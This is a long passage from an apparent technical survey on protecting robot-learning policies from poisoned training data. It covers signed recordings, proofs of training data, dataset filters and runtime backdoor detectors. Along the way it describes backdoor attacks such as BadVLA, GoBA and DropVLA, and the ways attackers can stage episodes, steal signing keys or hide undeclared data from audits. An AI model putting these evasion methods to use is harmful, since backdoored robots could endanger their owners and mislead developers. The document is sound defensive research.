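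Several organisations can also keep a log jointly on a private blockchain. *Hyperledger Fabric Blockchain and ROS 2 Integration for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2022) demonstrated this with mobile robots managing an inventory. In stress tests, the blockchain handled up to 183 entries per second. That is enough for six robots logging every step at 30 steps per second, or about 2,700 robots logging one hash per 15-second episode.

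In *Ringmaster*, Habeeb and Chen (2026) ran a drone's flight-control software in a trusted execution environment on a Raspberry Pi 4, so that the drone could keep flying safely even if an attacker took over the main operating system. Programs inside the environment handled 0% to 3% less data than ordinary programs. The environment could take in nearly 1 gigabyte per second, while two uncompressed video streams of 640 × 480 pixels at 30 frames per second need only about 55 megabytes per second. Speed alone would therefore probably not prevent a small robot from signing episodes inside a trusted execution environment.

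*Privaros* (2020) comes closer to attesting a recording. In this design for delivery drones, the protected area holds the drone's private key, stores the boot hashes and reports which applications the drone has started. *Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified* (2022) describes a scheme for autonomous devices in which the device signs its data together with a list of the software modules that processed it. For an episode, that list would include the camera driver, the video encoder and the recorder.

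### Known attacks against an attested recording

The table compares several manipulations with an episode that uncompromised hardware has signed as a whole. The comparison is inferred from published descriptions of the attacks and has not been tested experimentally.

| Manipulation | Signature on the recording |
|---|---|
| One frame repeated, actions replaced and trigger word added (smolVLA) | Fails |
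| Red dot drawn on the images and gripper command changed | Fails |
| Files replaced by malicious software or by a thief with the account's access token | Fails |
| Demonstration performed with a misleading object in view | Valid |
| False instruction typed before recording | Valid |
| False instruction added later as a separate label | Valid |

Bühler and Schutera made three edits to existing episodes, any one of which would stop the files from matching a signed original. An attacker could try to record a similar episode by typing the instruction with the trigger word, moving the arm to the fixed position and holding it there until the recording ended. The images would differ from the original poison, which showed the first frame throughout, so the staged version might work less well. If it did work, the attacker would need an attested robot but only 15 seconds of recording per episode.

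Zhou and colleagues made their GoBA demonstrations in simulation, so the demonstrations could not pass as recordings from an attested physical robot. If they were repeated on a real arm, they would pass, because the recordings would be accurate. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that, for signed media in general, verifying a signature cannot establish that the scene itself is true.

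If the robot signs the instruction with the rest of the episode, changing it later breaks the signature. But many instructions need correcting, and SmolVLA and MolmoAct2 both rewrote instructions after recording. A practical repository would therefore have to accept new instructions as separate labels, each signed by its author. Someone could then attach a false instruction to a genuine recording without invalidating the robot's signature on the frames and actions, though the label's signature would still identify whose key had signed it.

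These protections assume that the repository treats unsigned episodes differently from signed ones. If it accepts both on equal terms, an attacker can upload edited files without a signature.

### When the attacker owns the robot

In a community repository, the owner of the robot may be the attacker, with unlimited time to take it apart. Birkholz and colleagues note that physical possession makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier may choose to trust only devices on its own premises, which a public repository cannot do. Habeeb and Chen exclude physical attacks from their security claims, along with side-channel attacks, in which an attacker works out secrets from clues such as the time a calculation takes.

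Jang recounts how the security company ElcomSoft extracted signing keys from the firmware of Canon and Nikon cameras, which compromised both companies' systems for authenticating images. ElcomSoft announced these findings in 2010 and 2011. *On-Device Watermarking* (2025) recommends giving each camera or microphone its own key, stored in hardware. A repository could then block one stolen key without rejecting every camera of the same model.

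An attacker with one stolen key could still do a lot of damage, because they could use it to sign any number of invented episodes, and three poisoned episodes were enough in the Lego experiment. An attacker may not need to extract a key. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026), which covers drones, lists other ways to defeat attestation, including loading unsigned firmware, bypassing the start-up checks and breaking into the attestation service. A break-in at the service could affect every robot that depends on it.

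### Who could not take part

Requiring attestation would exclude many current contributors. The low-cost SO-100 and SO-101 arms supply more than half of the datasets in LeRobot's format, according to Cadene and colleagues. These self-built arms have no secure hardware to sign their joint readings. The owner's computer may contain a TPM, but the TPM cannot show that the readings came from real motors.

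The loss would be smaller if measured in episodes. Among the seven robot types for which Cadene and colleagues give figures, the two arms account for 136,809 of about 2.17 million episodes, or 6%. But a model like SmolVLA, which is pretrained entirely on community datasets, would probably lose much of its data. Some expensive robots would not qualify either. *Privadome* (2022), a design for protecting people's privacy from delivery drones, assumes some trusted hardware. But it does not assume that every drone has the processor feature that would keep unedited camera data inside the protected area, so it adapts the design to the drone's ordinary software.

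Approving software would be another obstacle. People in open-source robotics commonly adapt their tools, and if a hobbyist changes one line of the recording program, its hash no longer matches the approved version. Someone would have to review and approve each variant, or the repository would have to reject recordings made with it.

A repository could instead accept unattested episodes and label them. Similarly, RFC 9334 allows systems that cannot be attested to get reduced access instead of none. C2PA's certification programme also has graded assurance levels for signing certificates, according to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026). But a label would not help a developer tell the few poisoned episodes from the many legitimate ones recorded on cheap arms.

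### Identifying robots in people's homes

Attestation evidence can reveal a robot's model and software version, which would help an attacker find robots with known flaws. A unique key also links all the episodes from one robot. If the robot works in a home, one video that shows a name on an envelope could identify the household in all of that robot's episodes.

The repository does not need all the evidence. Birkholz and colleagues describe a passport model, in which the robot sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and presents that result to the repository. Similarly, a traveller shows a passport at the border instead of a birth certificate. The verifier still receives the details, and the result may contain some of them.

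Direct Anonymous Attestation lets a device show that it belongs to a large group of approved devices without revealing which one it is. However, if the repository cannot link a robot's uploads, it cannot find the other episodes from an owner found to have staged demonstrations. It also cannot determine whether a hundred accounts are using a hundred robots or one.

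## Proving which data a model was trained on

Many robot owners download a trained policy and never see the episodes it was trained on. Its developer may publish a signed dataset and signed weights, but each signature covers only its own files, so the developer could still have added three episodes from elsewhere or used a different dataset. Proving that the weights came from the published dataset requires evidence about the training run.

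In theory, an owner could repeat the training and compare the weights. That takes as much computation as the original run, and the weights would probably differ slightly even if the developer was honest. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a long sum can affect its result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors (GPUs) add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the hardware.

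### Rerunning a sample of the training steps

Training changes the weights in many small steps, each using a batch of examples. In the method introduced by *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), the trainer regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights at that moment. The trainer also records which examples went into each step, signatures of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. A verifier loads one checkpoint, reruns the recorded steps up to the next one, and compares the two results. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) expresses the test as

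d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε

Here θᵢ is a checkpoint, xᵢ is the recorded data, g is the training procedure, and d is the distance between two sets of weights. The tolerance ε has to be larger than ordinary rounding differences. According to *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), it should also be far smaller than the distance between two complete runs that differ only in their random choices.

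A dishonest trainer can hide changes within this tolerance. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that several different checkpoints may pass the same test. A trainer could make a small unrecorded change before each checkpoint, and Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) warn in *ReplayAudit* that such changes can add up. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes another trick, in which the trainer uses undeclared data first and records only the later training on declared data. To prevent this, the record has to begin from known starting weights.

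*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "proof of training data" for any procedure that convinces a verifier which data produced a model. In their procedure, the trainer commits to a random seed in advance, so it cannot pick convenient random numbers later. The verifier also checks whether a checkpoint performs unusually well on the examples the trainer claims to have just used, since models temporarily overfit to recent examples. These methods caught all the attacks then known from research on proof of learning. However, Liu and Sharma (2026) found in *Training Witnesses* that this kind of statistical test does not reliably detect extra, undeclared examples, which are what a manipulator would add.

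### Exact replay

More recent systems remove the tolerance by making each training step reproducible bit for bit. In ReplayAudit, the trainer hashes a record of every step and regularly saves everything needed to resume training, including the state of the random number generator. The verifier chooses which steps to rerun only after the trainer has sealed the records.

Xia and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a language model with 7 billion parameters for 100 steps, in which they planted two false reports and a skipped update. The verifier drew ten steps at random and accepted the first seven. It rejected the eighth, where the trainer had reported no change in the weights but the rerun produced one. Training took about 363 seconds and the check took 145. Separate checks aimed at the other two violations caught them. The prototype compares each batch with the trainer's record but does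 not yet prove that the batch came from the declared dataset.

If k of N steps are false and the verifier checks s steps at random, the chance of selecting at least one false step is

1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s steps from N. Ten checks in a run of 200 steps have a 5% chance of finding a single false step and a 41% chance of finding one of ten.

For a robot policy, the odds of detecting hidden training data depend on how the developer spreads it across training steps. In a hypothetical example, a developer declares 320 episodes but secretly adds three more of the same length, and each training step uses 64 randomly chosen frames. About 45% of steps then include a hidden frame, so checking ten steps would expose the extra data 99.7% of the time. But if each hidden episode has 450 frames, the developer could pack all the hidden frames into about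 21 steps. A verifier who checked 100 steps in a run of 10,000 would then select at least one of those 21 only 19% of the time. Replaying from the previous checkpoint covers some extra steps and improves these odds. It is uncertain whether poison concentrated in so few steps would create a lasting backdoor.

ReplayAudit tries to improve the odds of catching violations by favouring steps with unusual changes in the model's error or weights. In tests on a smaller model, this cut checking time by 49% and 67% when the cheat had quadrupled the learning rate at some steps. When the cheat had skipped updates, checking took 38% longer than with random selection. The researchers decided how many steps to check using their knowledge of the planted violations, which a real verifier would not have.

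Exact replay in ReplayAudit requires the same type of GPU and the same software. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction by fixing the order of every sum, so NVIDIA GPUs, ordinary processors and Apple chips produce identical results. They published the model's full training data and code, along with a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Training took 29.5 days on 48 GPUs, which is far too much computation for one volunteer to repeat, so they propose that many people each check a few steps.

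Developers may not want to publish their data and checkpoints. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests rerunning the training steps on a neutral computer cluster with no outside connection or permanent storage, while the verifier sees only hashes.

Liu and Sharma move most of the checking to the trainer's own computer. A program there signs a record of the data and weights at each step and reruns about 1% of the steps during training. The verifier only has to check the resulting certificate. In their tests, this almost always detected undeclared data in the amounts that earlier studies suggest are needed for effective poisoning. The certificate can also show that a particular example was not used. A robot developer might use this to show that a policy was not trained on BadLIBERO, although the check would miss edited copies of those episodes.

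The signing program is the weak point because it runs on a machine the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the trainer can neither alter nor imitate it. They call this an engineering assumption.

### Training inside attested hardware

A trainer can instead run the training program in a trusted execution environment, where remote attestation shows which program is running. The program hashes the dataset, trains the model, and signs the hash of the finished weights together with the hash of the data. In *GOAT* (2020), the protected area signs

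SHA-256(hash of weights, version number, hash of dataset, client's public key)

A robot owner with a certificate like this could hash the downloaded weights, check the signature, and compare the dataset's hash with the one its contributors signed. The data could stay private. Someone would still have to read the training program to make sure it does not load a second dataset. *Laminator* (2024) uses attested hardware in a similar way to back up "property cards", structured statements about a model and its training.

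Speed is a problem because the most widely available protected environments run on a computer's main processor, while training a large model needs GPUs. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) therefore keeps the weights inside the protected environment, sends the heaviest calculations to an unprotected GPU, and recomputes a random sample of the results. Because it checks only a sample, cheating that affects only a few steps can again go undetected.

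A dishonest trainer would have to break into the protected area or steal its signing key. With a stolen key, the trainer could sign any combination of dataset and weights. In 2018, researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract such keys from Intel's SGX, a widely used protected environment, and Intel released fixes. Physical attacks are also a risk, as with attested robots, because the trainer often owns the machine.

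### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier check that a calculation is correct without seeing its private inputs. The trainer first publishes commitments, short fingerprints that fix the data and weights without disclosing them. For each training step, the trainer proves that the new weights follow from the old weights and the committed data. The verifier can check this proof without rerunning the step.

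Most of the computation in a training step consists of very long sums. A technique called sumcheck lets a verifier check such a sum without adding up its terms. For example, suppose the trainer claims that f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3y + xy adds up to 15 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The trainer adds up the cases for y and sends the result, 5 + 5x. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 5 and 10, add up to 15.
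2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 4, for which the formula gives 25. The trainer sends f(4, y) = 9 + 7y. Its values at y = 0 and y = 1 are 9 and 16, which add up to 25.
3. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 6, for which the formula gives 51. The verifier then checks this against f itself, and f(4, 6) is indeed 51.

A trainer who falsely claimed a total of 16 could send 5 + 6x in the first round, since its values at x = 0 and x = 1 are 5 and 11, which add up to 16. At x = 4, this gives 29 instead of 25, so the trainer would have to keep lying and fail the last check unless the random numbers happened to hide the error. Real systems choose from so many numbers that an error is almost never hidden this way. A sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. The commitments let the verifier make the last check without seeing the private data, and extra masking hides the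 intermediate answers.

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier system, *zkDL* (2023), could handle image-recognition networks with tens of millions of parameters. The zkLoRA system handles language models with up to 13 billion parameters, but only for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. The verifier can check a fine-tuning step in under four seconds. According to a review, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), producing the proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself.

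*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes two related systems. Kaizen combines proofs across many training steps more efficiently. ZkAudit lets the trainer prove that the committed data produced the committed weights, and auditors can later request the result of a calculation on the hidden data.

### Verifiable fine-tuning with data provenance

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, October 2025) connects zero-knowledge proofs to provenance records. Before training, the developer publishes a hash tree root for the dataset and hashes of the starting weights and a manifest, which lists data sources, licences, preprocessing programs and training settings. Each training step's proof shows that the batch came from the committed dataset and that the update followed the manifest. The software then combines these proofs into one for the whole run.

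The final proof was about 4 megabytes, and a laptop checked it in under 0.2 seconds. Combining the proofs from 10,000 steps took 8.7 minutes on four GPUs. The proofs failed when the researchers secretly changed the learning rate. The method replaces some calculations with approximations that are easier to prove. This increased the model's perplexity by 2% to 3%, where higher perplexity means the model predicts text less well.

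The manifest can also limit how much each category of data contributes, and the proof shows that training stayed within those limits. The researchers used categories such as medical and financial text. If each contributor were treated as a category instead, a robot developer could prove, for example, that nobody had supplied more than 1% of the training samples.

These guarantees depend on the cryptography and on a truthful manifest. A developer who labels one person's uploads with ten contributors' names could still produce a valid proof. The statement being proved must also be complete. When Xia and colleagues left the base model's identity out of a related checker, a trainer could swap the model unnoticed. Leaving out the link to each batch allowed undeclared data to pass the check.

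### Costs, and the step to robot policies

| Study | Method | Largest model tested | Cost to the trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | Exact replay on matching hardware | 14 billion parameters | 13% to 50% more time for a 7-billion-parameter model |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Exact replay on different hardware | 1.61 billion | About 5 times the usual cost |
| Liu and Sharma | Certificate from the trainer's computer | 2.02 billion | Up to 19% more time |
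| Liao and colleagues | Zero-knowledge proof | 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds per step, plus commitments |
| Akgül and colleagues | Zero-knowledge proof | Not stated | 17 to 31 seconds per step |
| Akgül and colleagues | Attested hardware for data selection, added to the proof | Not stated | 3% to 6% more time |

Liao and colleagues used only one training example per step, whereas practical training uses many. At their fastest rate, proving 10,000 of these single-example steps would take two weeks.

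None of these studies tested a robot policy. A policy like OpenVLA, with 7 billion parameters, would not be too large for exact replay, but the verifier would have to decode every video frame into the same pixels as in the original training run and, for policies trained with flow matching, reproduce the same random noise. A zero-knowledge system would also need proofs for the parts of the policy that process images and generate movements.

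A larger gap arises because VLA developers usually start from a model that someone else trained. A proof of fine-tuning identifies the starting weights but does not cover the data used to train them. If those weights contain a backdoor, the proof will still be valid, and the backdoor may survive fine-tuning.

### Poison in the declared data

All three methods show at most that the developer used the declared data in the declared way. If that data includes a contributor's poisoned episodes, an honest developer will produce a valid proof for a backdoored policy. Xia and colleagues simulated this case, and their checks never detected it.

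Like a signature, the proof becomes more useful once someone identifies a poisoned episode. If the developer has published the hashes of all the training episodes, anyone can check whether a policy was trained on the poisoned one. If the hashes are private, owners have to rely on the developer to check, unless the certificate itself can show whether a given episode was used.

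## Detecting poisoned episodes and poisoned policies

Signatures and training proofs can help a developer trace a poisoned episode, but someone has to find it first. A developer can search the data before training or look for signs of a backdoor in the finished policy. Most tools for searching robot data were designed to remove clumsy or faulty demonstrations, so there is little evidence of how well they detect deliberate manipulation.

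### Checks on format and physics

Large projects already check automatically for broken data. *CogACT2* (2026) describes a pipeline that prepared 2.5 million episodes for training. The pipeline corrects camera names and invalid instructions, uses brightness statistics to find corrupted frames, and cuts out invalid stretches of motion. The filters in *Green-VLA* (2026) remove episodes with missing cameras or frames, episodes of suspicious length, and episodes in which the robot hardly moves.

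Checks like these would probably catch the poisoned episodes from the smolVLA experiment, which repeat one camera image and one target position throughout. Real cameras usually produce slightly different images even when nothing moves, so hundreds of identical frames in a row are suspicious. The commands are suspicious too, because they send the arm to a position it never reaches in the images.

A check on joint speeds needs only the recorded angles and the frame rate. Suppose an arm's joints can turn at most 300 degrees per second, and one joint goes from 20 to 80 degrees between two frames recorded a thirtieth of a second apart. The joint would have to turn at 60 × 30 = 1,800 degrees per second, so either frames are missing or someone has edited the file.

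Another check compares each command with what the robot did next. In the edited DropVLA recordings, for example, the command is to open the gripper, but the following frames should still show it holding the object. Legitimate data also sometimes fails this check, because motors lag behind their commands, clocks drift, and a gripper that closes on a bottle never reaches its fully closed position. Developers therefore have to set a tolerance for each type of robot.

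Replay in simulation applies the same idea to a whole episode. A program sends the recorded actions to a simulated copy of the robot and measures how far its path differs from the recorded one. If the simulation includes the objects in the scene, the program can also check whether the actions complete the instructed task. This would help detect staged demonstrations like those for GoBA, in which the movement did not match the instruction.

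Community datasets are hard to check by replaying episodes in simulation. They usually contain video and joint readings but no model of the scene, and a small error in simulated friction or position can make a grasp fail even though it worked on the real robot. A vision-language model could instead compare the video with the instruction, but it would also flag many unpoisoned episodes that have placeholder labels such as "task desc".

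### Scores for unusual episodes

An outlier score measures how much an episode differs from the rest. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) tested seven quality scores, including outlier scores, in a simple simulation of an arm that picks up an object and carries it to a goal. In one set of tests, 40% of the episodes had noise, trembling, detours or missing endings. In another, the gripper opened too early in 40% of the episodes, which resembles the DropVLA poison without its trigger.

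The table gives the AUROC of four of the scores. This is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen faulty episode as worse than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score gives 1.

| Score | What it examines | Noisy or incomplete episodes | Gripper opens too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | Statistics of the actions | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| Nearest neighbour | Similar episodes, including the robot's path | 0.87 | 0.86 |
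| Trajectory alignment | Agreement with the typical path | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Smoothness | Changes in speed | 0.48 | 0.24 |

The isolation forest, a general method for finding outliers, detected noisy episodes nearly perfectly but did little better than guessing when the robot took one wrong action at a decisive moment. The smoothness score tended to rate those faulty episodes above the sound ones, so a developer who used it as a filter would have discarded good data and kept faulty data.

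Finding faulty episodes did not guarantee a better policy either. Policies trained on the data with early releases succeeded in 36% of attempts, compared with 62.7% for policies trained only on sound episodes. Filtering by nearest neighbour raised the success rate to 48%. Trajectory alignment also detected many of the faults, but filtering with it raised the rate only to 37.3%. A related study, *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026), explains that a wrong action planted in a specific situation does not average out as a dataset grows, unlike random noise.

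Bedi used one simple task and trained only three policies for each setting. The share of faulty episodes was far above the roughly 1% used in many poisoning experiments. Nearest-neighbour scores might work better when poisoned episodes are rarer, because each would have fewer similar episodes nearby. They might work worse in a community dataset, where many honest episodes are unusual.

Some scores do not measure what a developer might expect. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CuraEval*, examined a published score that breaks a robot's movement into frequencies and adds up their strengths. They showed that the total equals

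T × (‖x₁‖² + ‖x₂‖² + … + ‖x_T‖²)

where T is the number of recorded positions and ‖x‖ is the gripper's distance from the origin. Shuffling the positions into a random order would leave this score unchanged, so it cannot distinguish a smooth movement from a jerky one. In practice it ranked episodes almost exactly by length, with a correlation of 0.999 on one task.

### Estimating what one episode changes

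An episode can look normal and still harm the policy, so some methods estimate its effect directly. The obvious test is to train the policy with and without the episode and compare the results. Doing this for thousands of episodes would be far too expensive, as *TUCO* (2026) notes, so researchers use a mathematical shortcut called an influence function. It estimates the change in a performance measure f from deleting episode z as

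(1/n) × ∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z)

Here n is the number of episodes, and ∇ℓ(z) shows how the error on episode z changes with the policy's parameters. H describes how sharply the total training error curves, which determines how far the parameters would move if the episode were removed. ∇f converts that movement into a change in performance.

The earlier cup example is simple enough to check by hand. One poisoned episode in 100, which placed the cup at 0.2 metres, moved the policy's placement from 0.8 to 0.794 metres, so retraining without it would move the placement back by 0.006 metres. Here the formula reduces to the gap between the policy's placement and the episode's, divided by the number of episodes, which gives (0.794 − 0.2) ÷ 100 = 0.00594 metres. This estimate is close to the true change of 0.006 metres and needs no retraining.

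*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to robots. It runs the trained policy several times and records whether each run succeeds. For every action in those runs, it estimates how much each demonstration made the policy favour that action. It scores each demonstration by adding these amounts for successful runs and subtracting them for failures. If demonstration A contributed 3 units to a successful run and 1 to a failed one, its score is 3 − 1 = 2. If demonstration B contributed 1 and 4, its score is 1 − 4 = −3, so CUPID would remove B first.

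One CUPID experiment resembles a backdoor. A robot had to pull a book from a shelf, and the right movement depended on whether another book lay on top of it. In the training data, each movement appeared more often with a particular background colour. The policy partly followed the background and succeeded in only 44% of attempts. After CUPID removed the misleading demonstrations, the success rate rose to 84%.

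CUPID could find those demonstrations because every test run had the background that caused the failures. A manipulator's trigger would normally be absent from test runs. In the toy duck version of the cup example, if the attack works as intended, the poisoned episodes don't change what the robot does at an ordinary shelf, so their estimated influence on ordinary runs would be close to zero. Influence estimates could be more useful after a triggered failure, when a developer can use them to look for the episodes that contributed to that run.

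The estimates are also unstable. Xu and colleagues' *CuraEval* applied CUPID with three separately trained policies, and the three rankings of the same 300 demonstrations correlated only weakly (0.16 to 0.31). The calculations took 36 hours on a data-centre GPU. In the main tests, no dataset filtered by CUPID or another method gave significantly better results than the full dataset.

A different approach compares each episode with a small set of demonstrations that someone has checked. *RoboDrop* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts training a policy on the unchecked data and calculates how each example would change the policy's parameters. It then does the same for checked examples with a similar instruction and similar images. If the two changes point in different directions, the unchecked example gets a low score. It averages the scores over each episode and removes the low-scoring group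 of episodes, or keeps every episode if the scores do not form two groups.

RoboDrop raised average success from 35% to 67.5% in tests on real robots with mistakes by inexperienced operators. It might suit poisoned data better than CUPID because it doesn't depend on the trigger appearing in a test run. A poisoned example with a duck on the shelf could be matched with checked examples of the same shelf without a duck, and the actions would conflict. RoboDrop's suitability for poisoned data is still a guess, because the published tests covered corrupted recordings and operator errors.

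Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IF-CPS*, deliberately inserted faulty demonstrations, at rates of 5% to 20%, in six small control tasks such as balancing a pendulum. Their combination of influence estimates beat the standard method in 18 of 24 settings, but the results varied widely. With 10% faulty data, the AUROC was 1.00 for the pendulum and 0.67 for a simulated drone. Removing about 30% of the demonstrations caught 12 to 20 of the 20 faulty ones, depending on the task.

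Those faults had no trigger. Apparently no one has published a test of a robot-data curation method against a triggered backdoor, so it is unknown how many poisoned episodes such a method would catch. Bühler and Schutera list as an open question the smallest number of poisoned episodes an auditor could detect, and how that number changes as datasets grow.

### The problem of false alarms

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when poison is rare. If three of the 22,900 episodes in SmolVLA's pretraining data are poisoned, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of clean episodes will flag about 229 clean episodes and at most three poisoned ones. The table shows the best case, in which the filter flags all three.

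| Honest episodes wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of flagged episodes that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 229 | 1.3% |
| 0.1% | 23 | 12% |
| 0.01% | 2 | 57% |

Bühler and Schutera projected 230 poisoned episodes for a pool of this size. With that many, the same 1% filter would raise 227 false alarms. If it also found all 230 poisoned episodes, about half of the flagged episodes would be poisoned. This share is higher because the pool contains more poisoned episodes, even though the filter is no more accurate.

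The harm from false alarms depends on what the developer does with flagged episodes. Deleting all 232 in the first example would remove only 1% of the data, though some might be unusual demonstrations that make a policy more versatile. Banning everyone who uploaded a flagged episode would punish many honest contributors. A flag can therefore justify excluding an episode or having a person review it, but it is weak evidence of misconduct.

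Grouping the flags by dataset makes them easier to review. With a 1% false-alarm rate, an honest dataset of 48 episodes has a 1.2% chance of getting three or more flags, so about six of SmolVLA's 481 datasets would reach that number by chance. If the three poisoned episodes were all in one dataset and the filter flagged them all, a reviewer could start with about seven datasets instead of 232 scattered episodes. However, false alarms would also cluster in some honest datasets, such as those from an unusual robot.

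The filter also has to catch every poisoned episode. If it has an 80% chance of catching each one, independently of the others, it catches all three only 51% of the time. One missed episode can matter in a small dataset, as the smolVLA experiment suggests, though it may have no effect in a pool of 22,900.

### Why success tests miss a backdoor

Developers normally test a policy by counting how often it completes its task. As the smolVLA experiment showed, this does not reveal a backdoor if the tests never include the trigger. Running more tests without the trigger would only measure the ordinary success rate more precisely.

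A developer could add unusual words and objects to the tests, but there are too many possibilities to cover. Even if poisoning slightly reduced ordinary performance, the drop could go unnoticed among other differences in the results. In *CuraEval*, Xu and colleagues evaluated policies from the same training runs under two procedures that differed in the saved version tested, the number of attempts and the starting conditions. Policies trained on filtered data had an average success rate of 86.7% under one procedure and 79.5% under the other.

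### Monitoring the policy while it runs

Defenders who monitor a policy's internal signals do not have to guess the trigger in advance. A VLA converts image patches and words into lists of numbers called tokens, then passes them through layers that produce the robot's actions. A trigger may disturb these internal signals before the robot visibly does anything wrong.

*TMT* (October 2026) presents a detector that learns what these signals look like in runs without a trigger. The detector uses two small networks and leaves the policy unchanged.

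One network learns the normal pattern of tokens entering the policy. As in SmolVLA's training, it receives a blend of real data X and random noise ε, and learns to predict ε − X. During monitoring, the detector gives it the tokens without any noise. Since the noise averages zero, the best prediction is then −X. The anomaly score is the average of

(X + prediction)²

If a familiar token has the value 3 and the network predicts −2.9, the score is 0.01. If an unfamiliar token has the value 7 and the network predicts −4, the score is 9.

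The other network predicts how the signals change from one layer to the next, and its prediction error gives a second score. The detector sets a threshold for each score using benign runs excluded from its training. It raises an alarm if either score exceeds its threshold.

The researchers trained it on benign runs of three simulated tasks and tested it on seven others, using three of the backdoors described earlier. They also tested *TrustVLA*, a detector that Fu, Guo and colleagues published in July 2026. It measures how uncertain the policy is about different parts of the image at each layer.

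| Backdoor | TMT: triggered runs detected | TMT: false alarms in benign runs | TrustVLA: triggered runs detected | TrustVLA: false alarms in benign runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 0.57% | 100% | 0.57% |
| GoBA | 83.4% | 8.57% | 18% | 50.9% |
| DropVLA | 73.6% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

GoBA is harder to detect because the robot approaches, grasps and moves an object much as it would in an ordinary task, while BadVLA disrupts the robot's behaviour more obviously. *TMT* reported that the detector, when trained on benign runs of every task, had detection rates of 100%, 95.4% and 100%, with false alarms in at most 1.6% of benign runs. An owner whose robot does a few fixed jobs can therefore expect better protection than one who keeps giving it new tasks.

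The results on new tasks depend on an earlier detection, because the second network monitors only one pair of neighbouring layers, which the detector selects after flagging and confirming a suspicious run on a familiar task. For GoBA, the first network alone caught 0.57% of triggered runs on new tasks, so nearly all detections came from the second. A robot that first encounters its trigger during a new task might have much weaker protection than the table indicates.

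Rare triggers create the same false-alarm problem as rare poisoned episodes. Suppose a robot with the GoBA backdoor performs 1,000 new tasks, and the trigger is present in one. At the rates in the table, the detector would raise about 86 false alarms and would probably catch the one real activation. If each alarm stopped the robot until a person checked it, the owner might soon turn the detector off.

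An alarm also has to come early enough. It came immediately for BadVLA, but for DropVLA it came an average of 5.7 policy queries after the trigger appeared, counting only runs with an alarm. Each query produces a series of actions, so the robot might already have dropped what it was holding.

The team also tested GoBA on a real WidowX arm, with an eggplant as the trigger. When instructed to put a carrot in a pot, the backdoored policy moved a knife towards the middle of the table instead. The detector caught every triggered run and raised no false alarms on two tasks it had not been trained on, with 30 runs each. A much simpler detector that used only the robot's joint states did equally well, so this attack may have been easy to detect. With only 60 benign runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5%.

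### Removing the trigger from the image

Some defences also try to let the robot finish its task. To find the small area of the image that causes the unusual signals, TrustVLA covers candidate areas one at a time and checks whether the signals return to normal. It then fills in the selected area from its surroundings and gives the altered image to the policy.

In their own simulations, Fu and colleagues detected 1,989 of 2,000 runs triggered by BadVLA and all 2,000 triggered by another attack, INFUSE, with no false alarms. Two simpler defences, compressing the images and adding noise, did not stop BadVLA at all. On a real arm, the backdoored policy succeeded in 17 of 30 trials on one task and 28 of 30 on another without the trigger. The trigger cut this to 1 of 30 on each task, and TrustVLA restored it to 15 and 24.

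Like BadVLA, INFUSE requires more control than a data contributor has. It plants its backdoor in parts of the model that later training hardly changes. In the later comparison, TrustVLA performed poorly on GoBA and DropVLA, which need only poisoned data.

*Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, September 2026) tested an image-cleaning defence on FANUC and xArm industrial robots. The researchers altered five training episodes, or 10% of the data, so that the robot would drop a screw or a reel of solder wire when an ordinary workshop object was in view. The attack worked in 8 to 10 of every 10 runs with the object in view, and the robots completed their tasks in 8 to 10 of every 10 runs without it.

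Their defence uses clean demonstrations to learn which parts of the image matter for the task, then removes suspicious areas from the rest of the image before it reaches the policy. The robot completed the sorting task in all five triggered runs, although the researchers also counted one attack as successful. Five runs are too few for a reliable rate. The defence had little effect on speed with a desktop GPU, but on a smaller computer suited to robots, the arm completed 29 cycles in ten minutes instead of 32.

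A method from February 2026 rebuilds the suspicious parts of the image. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Betrays*, first collect tokens from successful clean episodes and calculate their average μ and their spread Σ. For each new token b, they calculate

(b − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (b − μ)

The software measures each token's squared distance from the average, relative to the normal spread. For a single number with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 gives (6 ÷ 2)² = 9. The software selects tokens that are both unusually distant and unusually prominent in the policy's deeper layers. It then hides the matching parts of the image, and a separate network reconstructs them from what remains.

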